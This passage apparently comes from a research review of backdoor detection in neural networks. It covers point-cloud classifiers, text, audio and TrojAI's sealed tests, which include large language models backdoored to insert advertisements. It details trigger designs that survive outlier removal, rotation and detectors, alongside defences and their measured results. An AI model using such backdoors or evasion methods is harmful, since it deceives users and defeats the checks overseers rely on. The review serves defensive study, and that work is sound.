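The input does not have to look like a real object, so the defender needs no clean data. Poisoned samples all contain the same pattern, while ordinary objects of one class vary, so training ties the pattern unusually strongly to the target class. That class can therefore have a much larger margin than the others. The detector applies an order-statistic test like the one above to the largest margin.

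The group tested MM-BD on ten DGCNN classifiers backdoored with the inserted-cluster attack and ten clean ones. It detected seven of the backdoors and wrongly flagged two of the clean models. The group suggests that intrinsic backdoors may explain why MM-BD did worse here than on other data. But the samples are small, and the results are not far from the low end of those on CIFAR-10 photographs, where MM-BD detected 77% to 100% of backdoors, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 13% of clean models. The group did not test it on rotated or deformed point clouds, where dropping the assumption about the trigger would matter most.

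Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, observe that an ordinary class's score comes only from its intrinsic features, while the score of the attacker's target class also comes from the trigger. Their method therefore penalises search results that share a class's intrinsic features, using a penalty similar to the one in the group's search for trigger words. In a simplified linear model, blocking these features entirely reduces the best achievable score to zero for every class except the target.

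Adding this penalty to MM-BD, Neural Cleanse and other detectors improved their results on three image datasets. It might also help with point clouds, since a point that makes a flower pot resemble a plant should produce features typical of plants. The penalty would then serve the same purpose as r_t. A trigger that resembles the target class could evade it, as happened in the group's tests on language models.

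Other work searches for the trigger's effect inside the network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CEPA*, let the change to the input, δ, differ from sample to sample, but require all the changes to have nearly the same internal effect. For one source class and one target class t, the search minimises the average of

−log p_t(x + δ) + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x) − μ‖²

Here p_t is the probability of the target class, f(x) is the list of features at some layer, and μ is the shift that the samples should have in common. A large shift with little variation around it indicates a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the anomaly index based on the size of the shift at one layer was above 7 for the target class in each of four attacks, and 0.5 for a clean model. The check took about two hours for a model with ten classes and 40 hours for one with 100. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes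 the same approach.

Li and colleagues tested only photographs, and there appears to be no test of this approach on point clouds. It could in principle cover rotations and deformations, because different changes to the points may have a similar effect inside the network. This is less certain for inserted points because max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature. Suppose a trigger point has a value of 9 for some feature, and the largest value is 5 in one chair and 8 in another. The trigger raises both to 9, but the first shifts by 4 and the second by only 1. Searching for similar feature values after the change, instead of similar shifts, might therefore suit PointNet better.

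Some point-cloud models, such as autoencoders, have no classes. An autoencoder compresses a cloud into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the shape from it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Blackhole*, planted backdoors that make autoencoders output a shape chosen by the attacker. Xiang and colleagues' detector and MM-BD need classes to vote for or compare, so neither applies. A search for inputs that all lead to the same output, as in DRMGuard, would be a more natural starting point, but it would need an attack that works consistently. With ordinary poisoning, the autoencoders often reconstructed the original object despite the trigger, so the outputs would still vary.

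## Can triggered point clouds be filtered or recognised before they do harm?

A defender who cannot tell whether a classifier has a backdoor can still clean or check the point clouds that go into it. Unlike with photographs, the defender can delete some of the points or sample the object again, because a classifier like PointNet accepts any number of points. Doing this to the training data as well may stop the model from learning the backdoor.

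Some of these defences work well against the ball-shaped trigger that the first attacks placed beside an object. Later attacks put the trigger in the object's shape or in measurements other than position, and most of the defences fail against them.

### Removing stray points

Statistical outlier removal deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. For each point xᵢ, the defender calculates the average distance to its k nearest neighbours xⱼ:

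dᵢ = (1 / k) · Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The filter deletes the point if dᵢ exceeds the average of all these values by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

The points in a ball have each other as neighbours, so the result depends on k and on how many points the ball contains. In this invented example, neighbouring points in the ball are 0.05 apart and the object is 0.35 away:

| Neighbours k | Points in the ball | dᵢ for a point in the ball | Cut-off | Deleted? |
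|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | No |
| 30 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 30 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.16 | No |

In the second row, only nine of the 30 neighbours are in the ball and the other 21 are on the object, so the average is (9 × 0.05 + 21 × 0.35) / 30, or 0.26.

This probably explains why published tests disagree. *PointBA* (2021) used balls with up to 5% of a cloud's points and reported that the filter had almost no effect at its usual settings. The attack success rate fell by about 8% only when k reached 20. Gao and colleagues (2022) used a ball with 1% of the points, about ten, and set k to 30. They deleted the 100 points with the largest dᵢ from each training cloud, which cut the success rate on ModelNet10 from 100% to 17.2%. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a ball with 3% of the points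 and set k to 60. Filtering only the test inputs lowered the success rate on ModelNet40 from 98.9% to 46.5%.

In Gao and colleagues' test, deleting the ball from training clouds reduced accuracy on clean objects from 93.2% to 84.4%. With a different trigger that the filter could not remove, accuracy fell only to 92.9%. The larger drop probably occurred because the filter removed the balls from the poisoned clouds, which made up 10% of the training data, but left their false labels in place.

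### Rotating and resampling

*PointBA* also introduced a trigger that adds no stray points: the attacker rotates the whole object by about 10 degrees around the vertical axis. Outlier removal leaves this trigger intact. The usual countermeasure is to rotate the training objects at random. Gao and colleagues tried three ranges against a 10-degree trigger:

| Range of random rotations | Attack success rate |
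|---|---|
| 0 to 10 degrees | 97.5% |
| 0 to 20 degrees | 11.7% |
| 0 to 360 degrees | 3.4% |

With a wide range of random rotations, the training data contain many correctly labelled objects rotated by about 10 degrees, so that rotation no longer predicts the target. The narrow range apparently left the trigger distinctive. But Feng and colleagues also used a maximum of 10 degrees and measured a success rate of only 7.7%, so the exact set-up matters. The axis also matters, since in the *PointBA* tests only random rotation around the vertical axis stopped the rotation trigger.

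When Gao and colleagues used resampling alone, keeping a random subset of each training cloud's points, the ball trigger's success rate stayed at 100%, presumably because enough of the ball remained. They also tried DUP-Net, which removes outliers and then uses a neural network to increase the number of points from 1,024 to 2,048. This cut the ball trigger's success rate to 14.4% but left the rotation trigger's at 98.7%.

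### Triggers that survive the cleaning

Gao and colleagues designed the IRBA attack to survive these steps. It bends an object slightly, by different amounts in different places. The bending creates no isolated points for outlier removal to find, and rotating the whole object does not reproduce it.

*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (December 2024) presents SRBA, an attack that shifts an additional measurement, such as the strength of the laser reflection, without moving any points. The paper compares five triggers on PointNet classifiers trained on KITTI street scans. The table shows the success rates as more cleaning steps were added to the training.

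| Trigger | No cleaning | Outlier removal | Outlier removal and rotation | All seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Whole-object rotation | 62.8% | 61.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Local bending (IRBA) | 74.3% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 21.6% |
| Distortion by a reconstruction network (MirrorAttack) | 86.1% | 75.4% | 75.9% | 3.8% |
| Shifted reflection strength (SRBA) | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

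The other five steps rotate the cloud around all three axes, rescale it, move it, drop points and add small random displacements. All seven steps act on coordinates, so they do not change SRBA's trigger. They also lowered the SRBA model's accuracy on clean objects from 86.5% to 80.4%.

Defenders who know about a trigger can target it during training, with mixed results. Against IRBA, Gao and colleagues added random bending of the same kind during training. In the best of ten settings, this lowered the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 55.4%, and accuracy on clean objects was still 92.8%. Against SRBA, its developers added random noise to the reflection values during training. The success rate stayed at 83% to 84% when the attacker had altered 200 to 800 points per cloud, but fell to 33% at 1,024 points. They call this defence ineffective, and an attacker can avoid it by leaving some points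 unaltered. They did not test the simpler option of training without the reflection values, which might reduce accuracy.

Feng and colleagues' attack, SPBA, makes small changes where the surface already curves irregularly, because people are less likely to notice them. It moves 452 of the 1,024 points on average. Because the trigger is not confined to a small isolated group of points, removing outliers lowered the attack's success rate only from 98.0% to 97.4%. Of six kinds of random alteration during training, small random displacements worked best, but the attack still succeeded 95.0% of the time. A defender might not be able to make such alterations, because Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training. They tested only computer-designed objects and left open whether the trigger would survive a real scanner.

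### Watching how the prediction reacts

STRIP blends an input with clean ones and flags it if the model's predictions stay unusually certain. Blending two point clouds means combining all their points into one cloud. In PointNet, a trigger ball that produces the largest value of a feature usually still does so after blending.

In the SRBA paper's tests, STRIP clearly separated point clouds containing a ball trigger from clean ones, but with SRBA's own trigger, the entropy distributions of triggered and clean clouds were nearly identical. STRIP relies on the trigger surviving when a cloud is merged with others, and the points added in merging have normal reflection values that disrupt SRBA's pattern.

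*PointCRT* (2023) describes a detector that corrupts the incoming cloud instead of merging it with another. For each kind of corruption, the detector records the lowest severity that changes the predicted class. An invented example with five levels of severity shows how these scores might look:

| Corruption | Clean chair | Chair with a ball | Chair with a rotation trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random displacements | 3 | No change | 4 |
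| Dropped points | 4 | No change | 5 |
| Rotation | 5 | No change | 1 |

A second classifier then labels the list of scores as normal or abnormal, so it can learn to flag predictions that are unusually fragile under one corruption as well as those that are unusually steady. The average AUC was above 0.934 and the average F1 score above 0.864. The paper also reports that earlier image detectors, which likewise made no assumptions about the trigger, did not work well on point clouds.

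In Feng and colleagues' later test, PointCRT had an AUC of 0.975 for the ball trigger but only 0.778 for whole-object rotation. SPBA was harder to detect than every trigger except rotation, so its AUC was between 0.78 and 0.93. PointCRT can therefore still recognise many SPBA inputs that outlier removal would leave unchanged. Random rotation during training works well against the rotation trigger, which PointCRT detected least reliably.

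### Cutting away one region at a time

PointCRT needs clean reference samples, but *CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender has only the classifier. The method divides the space around an object into eight equal regions and makes eight copies of the cloud, each missing one region. It repeats this with the dividing planes turned by 45 degrees around each of the three axes, for 32 copies in total.

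Suppose a pedestrian carries a ball that makes the classifier output "car". Ideally, the ball lies in exactly one region of each division. The classifier then labels 28 copies "car" and the four without the ball "pedestrian". CloudFort flags a possible trigger if the labels differ within at least three of the four divisions but include only a few classes overall. It then chooses the class whose number of votes is closest to four. If it flags none, it keeps the classifier's ordinary output.

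Lan and colleagues tested the method on ModelNet40 against the inserted-cluster attack, with eight pairs of source and target class. For seven pairs, the attack's success rate was at most 14% on all three designs tested. For the eighth, which turned cars into plants, it was still 94% on PointNet, 76% on PointNet++ and 63% on DGCNN.

Lan and colleagues suspect that the classifier's features for cars and plants are too similar. If the classifier also labels a car with a missing region as a plant, the votes agree and CloudFort detects nothing suspicious. Their evidence is thin, since it consists of one car that lay among the plants in a two-dimensional plot of the features. On PointNet, attacks meant to get cars labelled as flower pots had a success rate of only 6%, and those meant to get them labelled as bathtubs only 18%.

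The defence also seems to reduce normal accuracy, although Lan and colleagues describe it as preserved. Accuracy on clean objects was 79% to 85% with the defence, while Gao and colleagues measured 89% to 92% for clean versions of the same three designs. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models separately.

CloudFort assumes that removing one region can remove the trigger. A rotation, a bend or a shift in reflection strength affects points all over the object, so the trigger would probably survive in most copies. If all 32 predictions were the attacker's target class, CloudFort would accept that class as correct. An attacker using a ball as the trigger could also place it at the centre of the object, where all eight regions meet, so that no copy loses the whole ball.

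### Deleting the most influential points

A filter can use the classifier itself to decide which points to delete. Li, Lu and colleagues, in *PointCVaR*, presented such a method at the AAAI conference in 2024. They define a point's risk as the size of the gradient

rᵢ = ‖∂S / ∂xᵢ‖

where S combines the classification loss with a measure of how evenly spaced the points are. A high risk means that a small change to the point would change S a lot. The full method averages this over several layers of the network.

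Li and colleagues delete points to minimise conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes, for example the highest 1% of the risks. In practice, they delete the points with the highest risks, either 8% of the cloud at once or 5% in 20 rounds, with new gradients in each round.

The table gives the accuracy on ModelNet40 objects with a small ball beside them:

| Design | No filter | Outlier removal | Risk, one round | Risk, 20 rounds |
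|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 85.7% |
| DGCNN | 4.1% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| PCT | 4.1% | 55.0% | 83.6% | 87.7% |
| GDANet | 4.1% | 37.3% | 87.6% | 88.7% |

On PointNet, even five rounds of filtering raised accuracy only to 35.8%. Max pooling is a likely reason, because points in the ball that supply no maximum have little or no risk at first. Once the filter deletes the influential points, others in the ball supply the maxima, and the filter has to recalculate the risks to find them.

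The 20-round version also removes useful points from clean objects. Accuracy on clean data was 85%, compared with 88.5% for the one-round version. Lan and colleagues write that this method has limited effect against backdoors, but they report no test of it, and the results above contradict their claim for the ball trigger.

Li and colleagues tested their method only on the ball trigger. The method assumes that a few very influential points carry the trigger. Feng and colleagues marked the 40 most influential points in each cloud. With the ball trigger, these points clearly showed the ball, but with SPBA they looked much like those of a clean model. SRBA's developers got a similar result with another measure of influence. Deleting 5% of the points would therefore probably leave most of an SPBA or SRBA trigger in place.

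### Finding poisoned clouds in the training data

Deleting whole poisoned clouds before training also removes their false labels. *FLARE*, a filter from 2025, divides the training samples into two groups according to their activations in the network's hidden layers and treats the more stable group as poisoned. It does not depend on the type of input, so Feng and colleagues could apply it to DGCNN models trained on ModelNet40:

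| Trigger | Share of poisoned clouds found |
|---|---|
| Whole-object rotation | 62.0% |
| Ball | 56.9% |
| Local bending (IRBA) | 48.0% |
| Small patches (SPBA) | 29.8% |

SPBA would probably still succeed if 70% of its poisoned clouds went undetected. Feng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data, so about 7% would remain poisoned. In a separate test on PointNet++, SPBA succeeded 96.3% of the time with only 2.5% of the data poisoned. Spectral signatures did no better against SRBA. In a test with 3,000 clean and 500 poisoned clouds, the two groups' scores overlapped too much to separate them.

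*STONE* (November 2025) describes an attack that spreads the poisoned clouds over several target classes. The trigger is always a ball, and its position determines the target. With four targets and 1% of the training data poisoned, most success rates were above 90%. At 0.3%, or about seven poisoned clouds per target on ModelNet40, the average success rate on PointNet was still above 50% in the hardest case. A filter that looks for outliers within each class would have very few poisoned examples to find.

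Having several targets does not help the attacker against STRIP, PointCRT or CloudFort, which examine one input at a time. STONE's ball also has only 1% of the points, the same share as the ball in Gao and colleagues' test, which outlier removal largely defeated. Another version uses two balls for each target. If they lie in different regions, CloudFort always leaves at least one in place, though one ball might not be enough to activate the backdoor.

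Feng and colleagues also mention cross-modal object restoration, which rebuilds the point cloud using another kind of data, but they did not test it. In principle it could undo a bend that outlier removal misses, but it would need a second source of data that the attacker has not altered.

### Full driving scenes

All the tests so far used clouds of single objects. A laser scan of a street contains around 100,000 points and many objects, and a detector has to draw a box around each object and name its class. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) planted a backdoor that makes such detectors report pedestrians and cyclists as cars.

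The trigger is a patch of 250 points at the centre of an object's box. The attacker adds it only to cars in the training scenes, so every label stays correct. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the detector PointPillars misclassified 73% of the triggered objects. Sometimes it missed a triggered pedestrian or cyclist, or reported a car where there was none.

These results come from experiments on public driving data with patches added by computer. Parsons and Li argue that a real object could plausibly produce the patch in a laser scan, but they leave a physical test to future work. They also reason that the poisoned scenes are hard to find by inspection or conventional filtering because their labels are correct.

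The single-object filters would probably have trouble here, given how they work. Each point in a patch of 250 closely spaced points has more than 30 near neighbours, so outlier removal with k at 30 would probably keep the patch. The same filter might delete a distant pedestrian, because laser scans become sparser with distance. Deleting the riskiest 5% of the points would remove 5,000 points, enough to erase several small objects along with the patch.

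A defender could cut out each detected object and check it separately, but the patch sits at the centre of the box, where CloudFort is least effective. PointCRT would need a rule for objects that disappear under corruption, because a missing box has no class to compare.

### Models that rebuild shapes

The backdoored autoencoders in *Information Blackhole* (2026) output shapes instead of classes. Outlier removal still applies because it uses only the input points. STRIP, PointCRT and CloudFort need class predictions, so to adapt them a defender would have to compare output shapes and decide how large a difference counts as a change.

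An easier check may be to measure the distance between the autoencoder's input and output clouds, which should closely match. If a chair goes in and an airplane comes out, the distance will be large. Unusual but harmless objects would cause some false alarms, and the check would miss an attack whose target shape is close to the original. The defender would also have to run the full reconstruction, which a system that uses only the compressed list of numbers would otherwise skip.

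## Does a detector built for one kind of data work on another?

In principle, a few detectors need no redesign for a new kind of data, because they rely on properties that almost all neural networks share, such as outputs that change with the input or weights that a program can read as numbers. Researchers have tried them on pictures, text, speech, electricity readings, game-playing agents and malware classifiers. They often score well, but many were trained on example models that closely resembled the test models.

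### One test for pictures, text and sound

Gao and colleagues adapted STRIP to text by replacing words, and to sound by adding a clean recording to the incoming one, much as STRIP blends two pictures. They call the combined method STRIP-ViTA, for vision, text and audio. Only the disturbance changes between kinds of data. The table gives the miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

| Data | Disturbance | Network | Triggered inputs missed |
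|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and traffic signs | Blend with another picture | Convolutional | 0% |
| Film reviews | Replace 70% of the words | LSTM | 2.05% |
| Consumer complaints | Replace 70% of the words | LSTM | 3.5% |
| Consumer complaints | Replace 70% of the words | Convolutional | 0.15% |
| Spoken digits | Add another recording | Convolutional (1D) | 5.3% |
| Spoken digits | Add another recording | Convolutional (2D, on a spectrogram) | 5.45% |

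The detector had its highest miss rates on sound, although the disturbance needed far less redesign for sound than for text. Some of the triggered recordings had failed to activate the backdoor. Leaving these out lowered the 1D network's miss rate to 3.55% but did not change the other network's. The choice of network can therefore matter as much as the kind of data.

All these models are classifiers, and each has a trigger that works on any input. *TIJO* (2023) describes a harder case, in which models answer questions about pictures and the backdoor needs one trigger in the picture and another in the question. STRIP-ViTA missed 67% of the triggered inputs in this case, even at a false-alarm rate of 10%, probably because the disturbance disables the backdoor if it destroys either trigger. If each trigger survived independently in 60% of the disturbed copies, both would survive in only 36%.

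### Learning from other models

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD, a method that trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models. The defender first trains many *shadow models* for the same task as the suspect model, half clean and half with backdoors. Each backdoor has a random trigger, position, transparency and target.

The defender then feeds a few queries x₁ … x_k to each shadow model f and joins the outputs into one list:

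R(f) = [f(x₁), …, f(x_k)]

With ten queries and ten classes, the list has 100 numbers. A small network, the *meta-classifier*, turns it into a suspicion score. Training adjusts the meta-classifier's weights θ and the queries together to minimise

Σ loss(META(R(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ)

where bᵢ is 1 for a backdoored shadow model and 0 for a clean one. The queries start as random noise and become inputs to which clean and backdoored models respond differently. Without this tuning, the AUC fell by as much as 30 percentage points.

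To check a suspect model, the defender needs only its outputs for the ten queries. For text models, the defender also needs access to the embedding layer, because the method tunes embeddings instead of words.

Xu and colleagues compared MNTD with four older defences: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, spectral signatures and activation clustering, which looks for two groups among the training samples' features. The table gives the AUC for MNTD and for the best of the four.

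| Data | Trigger | MNTD | Best older defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small patch | 0.998 | 0.924 (Neural Cleanse) |
| Handwritten digits | Blended over the whole picture | 1.000 | 0.899 (Neural Cleanse) |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Small patch | 0.920 | 0.884 (spectral signatures) |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Blended over the whole picture | 0.955 | 0.815 (STRIP) |
| Speech commands | Short sound | 0.999 | 0.912 (Neural Cleanse) |
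| Speech commands | Blended over the whole recording | 0.998 | 0.967 (Neural Cleanse) |
| Electricity use | One to five altered hours | 0.981 | 0.565 (spectral signatures) |
| Electricity use | Blended over the whole record | 1.000 | 0.935 (activation clustering) |
| Film reviews | One or two words | 0.892 | 0.957 (spectral signatures) |

The comparison favours MNTD because three of the older defences examine inputs or training data, so the researchers had to average or otherwise convert their scores into one score per model. The researchers could not run Neural Cleanse on the last three tests, which have only two classes.

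Xu and colleagues call the electricity data tabular, but each record is a series of half-hourly readings, which an LSTM classifies as coming from a home or a business. The detector therefore worked on a time-series model, though that model was a classifier, not a forecaster.

The same method worked on every kind of data tested, but each task needed its own detector, built with its own shadow models and queries. For the digits, training 4,096 shadow models took about 14 hours, after which checking a suspect model took 3 milliseconds. If each shadow model took an hour to train, training that many would take 171 days. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) object that a developer who receives a single model from a supplier often lacks both the resources and the expertise to train alternatives.

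In the main tests, the attacker's triggers came from almost the same random distribution as the defender's, so Xu and colleagues also tried unfamiliar attacks. On pictures, the AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for new trigger shapes and between 0.93 and 1.00 for two attacks that do not poison the training data. The check on those two attacks covers only pictures because they rarely succeeded on other kinds of data. With an unfamiliar network design, on photographs of cats and dogs, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90.

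An attacker who knows MNTD's meta-classifier and its queries can train a backdoored model to get a low score, and this attack always defeated MNTD. Xu and colleagues responded by giving the meta-classifier secret random weights and tuning only the queries. With this defence, the AUC against such an attacker was between 0.76 and 0.97.

### Sealed tests on 19,264 models

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began in 2020. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Adding up the datasets that Reese and colleagues list in the final report gives these totals:

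| Kind of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as classifying sentiment | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, including PDF malware | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

The list contains no time-series forecasters, speech recognisers, point-cloud classifiers or models that read scanned pages. One set of agents steers using a simulated laser scanner, but the scanner gives them the direction and distance of labelled objects, not a point cloud.

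In a typical detection round, teams received labelled models for developing their detectors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept a test set, and usually also a holdout set, hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on the hidden models without a network connection. This prevented the teams from inspecting the test models by hand.

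The programme first used cross-entropy as its main measure, which penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor produces a loss of 2.3, and giving it 99.9% produces a loss of 6.9, although both lead to the same wrong verdict. Always answering 50% produces a loss of 0.69. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the programme eventually switched to the AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

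### Reading the weights without any input

A detector that examines only a model's weights requires no information about whether the model processes images or text. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) examined whether a simple linear formula could separate clean models from backdoored ones.

Their detector treats each weight as a separate feature. It first rescales the weights and subtracts those of a reference model, usually the pretrained model from which all the others started. It then keeps the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the labelled models. Within these, it scores each weight by

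|AUC − 0.5|

where the AUC measures how well that weight alone separates the two groups. The 1,000 weights with the highest scores go into a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a learned coefficient and converts the sum into a probability.

Huster and colleagues found no simple explanation for why this works. In one TrojAI round, the overall weight sizes of backdoored and clean models overlapped too much to serve as a direct test, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier still got 64% of the models right from the sizes of the individual blocks.

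A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used summary statistics of each layer instead, such as the mean, the spread and the singular values. The table shows the AUCs for both approaches and for the best other entry where Reese and colleagues list one.

| Round | Linear classifier | ICSI's statistics | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
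| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| PDF malware | – | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents on a grid with lava | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Agents on a grid with random lava | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Second malware round | – | 0.99 | – |
| Third malware round | – | 0.72 | – |

The probabilities were sometimes less useful than the rankings. In the third malware round, the ICSI detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than a detector that always answered 50% would have scored.

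Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and does best on small models when reference models are available. In one ICSI experiment that kept the data and type of trigger the same, detection became less accurate as the models grew. This could be because a larger network has more room to spread a backdoor across many small changes, or because it gives the detector more features, which requires more example models to learn from. The experiment cannot separate these two causes. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) describes a newer detector that also assumes access to a reference, in this case a clean version of the model from before fine-tuning.

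### A new search for each kind of data

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. They also found that moving a technique to a new domain took significant work, even when the basic idea stayed much the same. For example, to work on text, PICCOLO and DBS had to replace adjustable pixels with weighted mixtures of words.

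Object detection required a different change because an object detector draws many boxes on one picture and gives each a class. A search therefore has to consider which objects the trigger affects and where the trigger is, as well as the target. Neural Cleanse and ABS, another image scanner, needed about 50 hours per model on average, but the round allowed ten minutes.

A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built a faster search, ODSCAN. It first picks the pairs of classes that look most suspicious. It then optimises a trigger against all the boxes for a few steps and continues with only the boxes that move most clearly towards the target class. It also restricts the trigger to polygons, which helps it find the trigger's exact shape when the model ignores similar patches. On 594 models, ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six adapted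 image scanners.

*TIJO* searches for both triggers at once in models that answer questions about pictures. It adjusts the features that an object detector extracts from the picture instead of the pixels, because the extraction is a separate step before the question-answering model. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the AUC for the paired triggers from 0.6 to 0.92.

### When a detector learns the test

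A detector that learns from example models can *overfit* by learning peculiarities of those models that have nothing to do with backdoors. Weight analysis is especially prone to this because it has so many features to choose from. Suppose a defender has ten clean and ten backdoored models, each with 10 million weights. A weight unrelated to the backdoors has a 2 in 184,756 chance of being higher in every model of one group than in every model of the other. About 108 weights would therefore separate the two groups perfectly by chance.

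Teams could also overfit to the hidden test models by submitting a new version roughly every 12 hours and keeping whichever changes raised their score. NIST used the holdout models to measure this overfitting. The programme reduced the number of labelled models, from 1,000 in the first image round to 12 in the first round on large language models, to encourage more general detectors.

The two object-detection rounds suggest how much a detector can depend on similar training examples. The 2022 round used one dataset and two network designs, which Reese and colleagues say favoured classifiers trained on other models. The 2023 round used several datasets and three designs, and the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.52, while ODSCAN's fell only from 0.951 to 0.926. The 2023 round also had more varied triggers, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

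### Backdoors that come from ordinary training

Intrinsic backdoors, or natural trojans, cause false alarms in any detector that looks for effective triggers. For example, a model may learn from its training pictures that cows stand on grass, and then rely on the grass to recognise a cow. Xiang and colleagues found the same problem in clean point-cloud classifiers, where added points can act as triggers.

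The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method tests whether a trigger found by another scanner is natural. Suppose the trigger makes a model classify pictures of Alex as Brian. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of Alex and Brian, also swap the model's predictions. It then finds the corresponding set for pictures of Alex with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger is probably natural, imitating an ordinary difference between the two faces.

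Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17% to 41%. Ex-Ray compares pairs of classes, so it would need another definition of an ordinary difference to work on a forecaster, which has no classes.

TrojAI's organisers tried to make planted backdoors easier to distinguish from natural ones by training models to resist adversarial examples and leaving out those that were not accurate enough. False alarms were still a major problem. Models downloaded from the internet have not necessarily been screened this way, so detectors may raise more false alarms in practice.

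Popovic and colleagues count any sufficiently effective trigger as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. This definition suits a developer deciding whether a model is safe to use, but not an investigator trying to find out whether a supplier tampered with it.

### Shared ideas or similar test models?

These results may mean that the general ideas transfer and only the search space has to be rebuilt. Trigger inversion supports this, since searches for pixels, words and patches on objects all produced good detectors. *DeBackdoor* explicitly separates the search space from the search procedure. The defender describes the possible types of trigger, and the same procedure then looks for one that works. But all its trigger types are for images, so it does not show that the procedure works on other data.

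A detector for reinforcement-learning agents gives more direct support. It measures how strongly an agent's choices and expected rewards react to small changes in what the agent sees. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 in the first lava round, where the trigger was an unnatural change to the agent's observations. In the next round, the trigger was a cross of lava squares that could occur naturally, and the detector still had an AUC of 0.98 without tuning for the new environment. But in both rounds the trigger made the agents walk into lava, so the change between rounds was much smaller than a change from pictures to text.

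Alternatively, the detectors may seem general because the organisers made the test models in similar ways. The best evidence for this comes from weight analysis. In most TrojAI rounds, all models of one design started from the same pretrained model, so a weight in a given position had a similar role in each. Models that start from random weights can store the same neurons in a different order. On such models from a separate 2022 competition, the linear classifier's AUC was only 0.54 for handwritten digits and 0.44 for traffic signs.

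Huster and colleagues largely solved this by sorting the weights within each block by size, so their order no longer mattered. The AUCs rose to 0.87 and 0.90. But for one design in TrojAI's 2022 image round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, so the detector had been using the positions of the weights. Shared initial weights cannot explain every success, because the agents in the lava rounds started from random weights and the unsorted classifier still reached AUCs of 1.00 and 0.89.

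Trigger inversion also benefited from how the organisers built the tests. ODSCAN searches for polygons, and the organisers used polygons as triggers. BAIT got its perfect score in the first round on large language models, where the backdoors linked a fixed phrase to a fixed answer. Reese and colleagues found these backdoors unusually easy to detect, and another method, which looks for memorised text, also had a perfect AUC there. The organisers later trained models to add an advertisement related to the user's question, so the wording was different each time.

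The first reading therefore fits trigger inversion better, if the defender knows roughly what to search for. The second reading fits detectors that learn from other models, which did well when the new models resembled the ones they had learned from. TrojAI cannot show whether either pattern holds for forecasters. The best teams in the Trojan Horse Hunt recovered triggers with a rebuilt search, but they knew the models would repeat the trigger in their forecasts.
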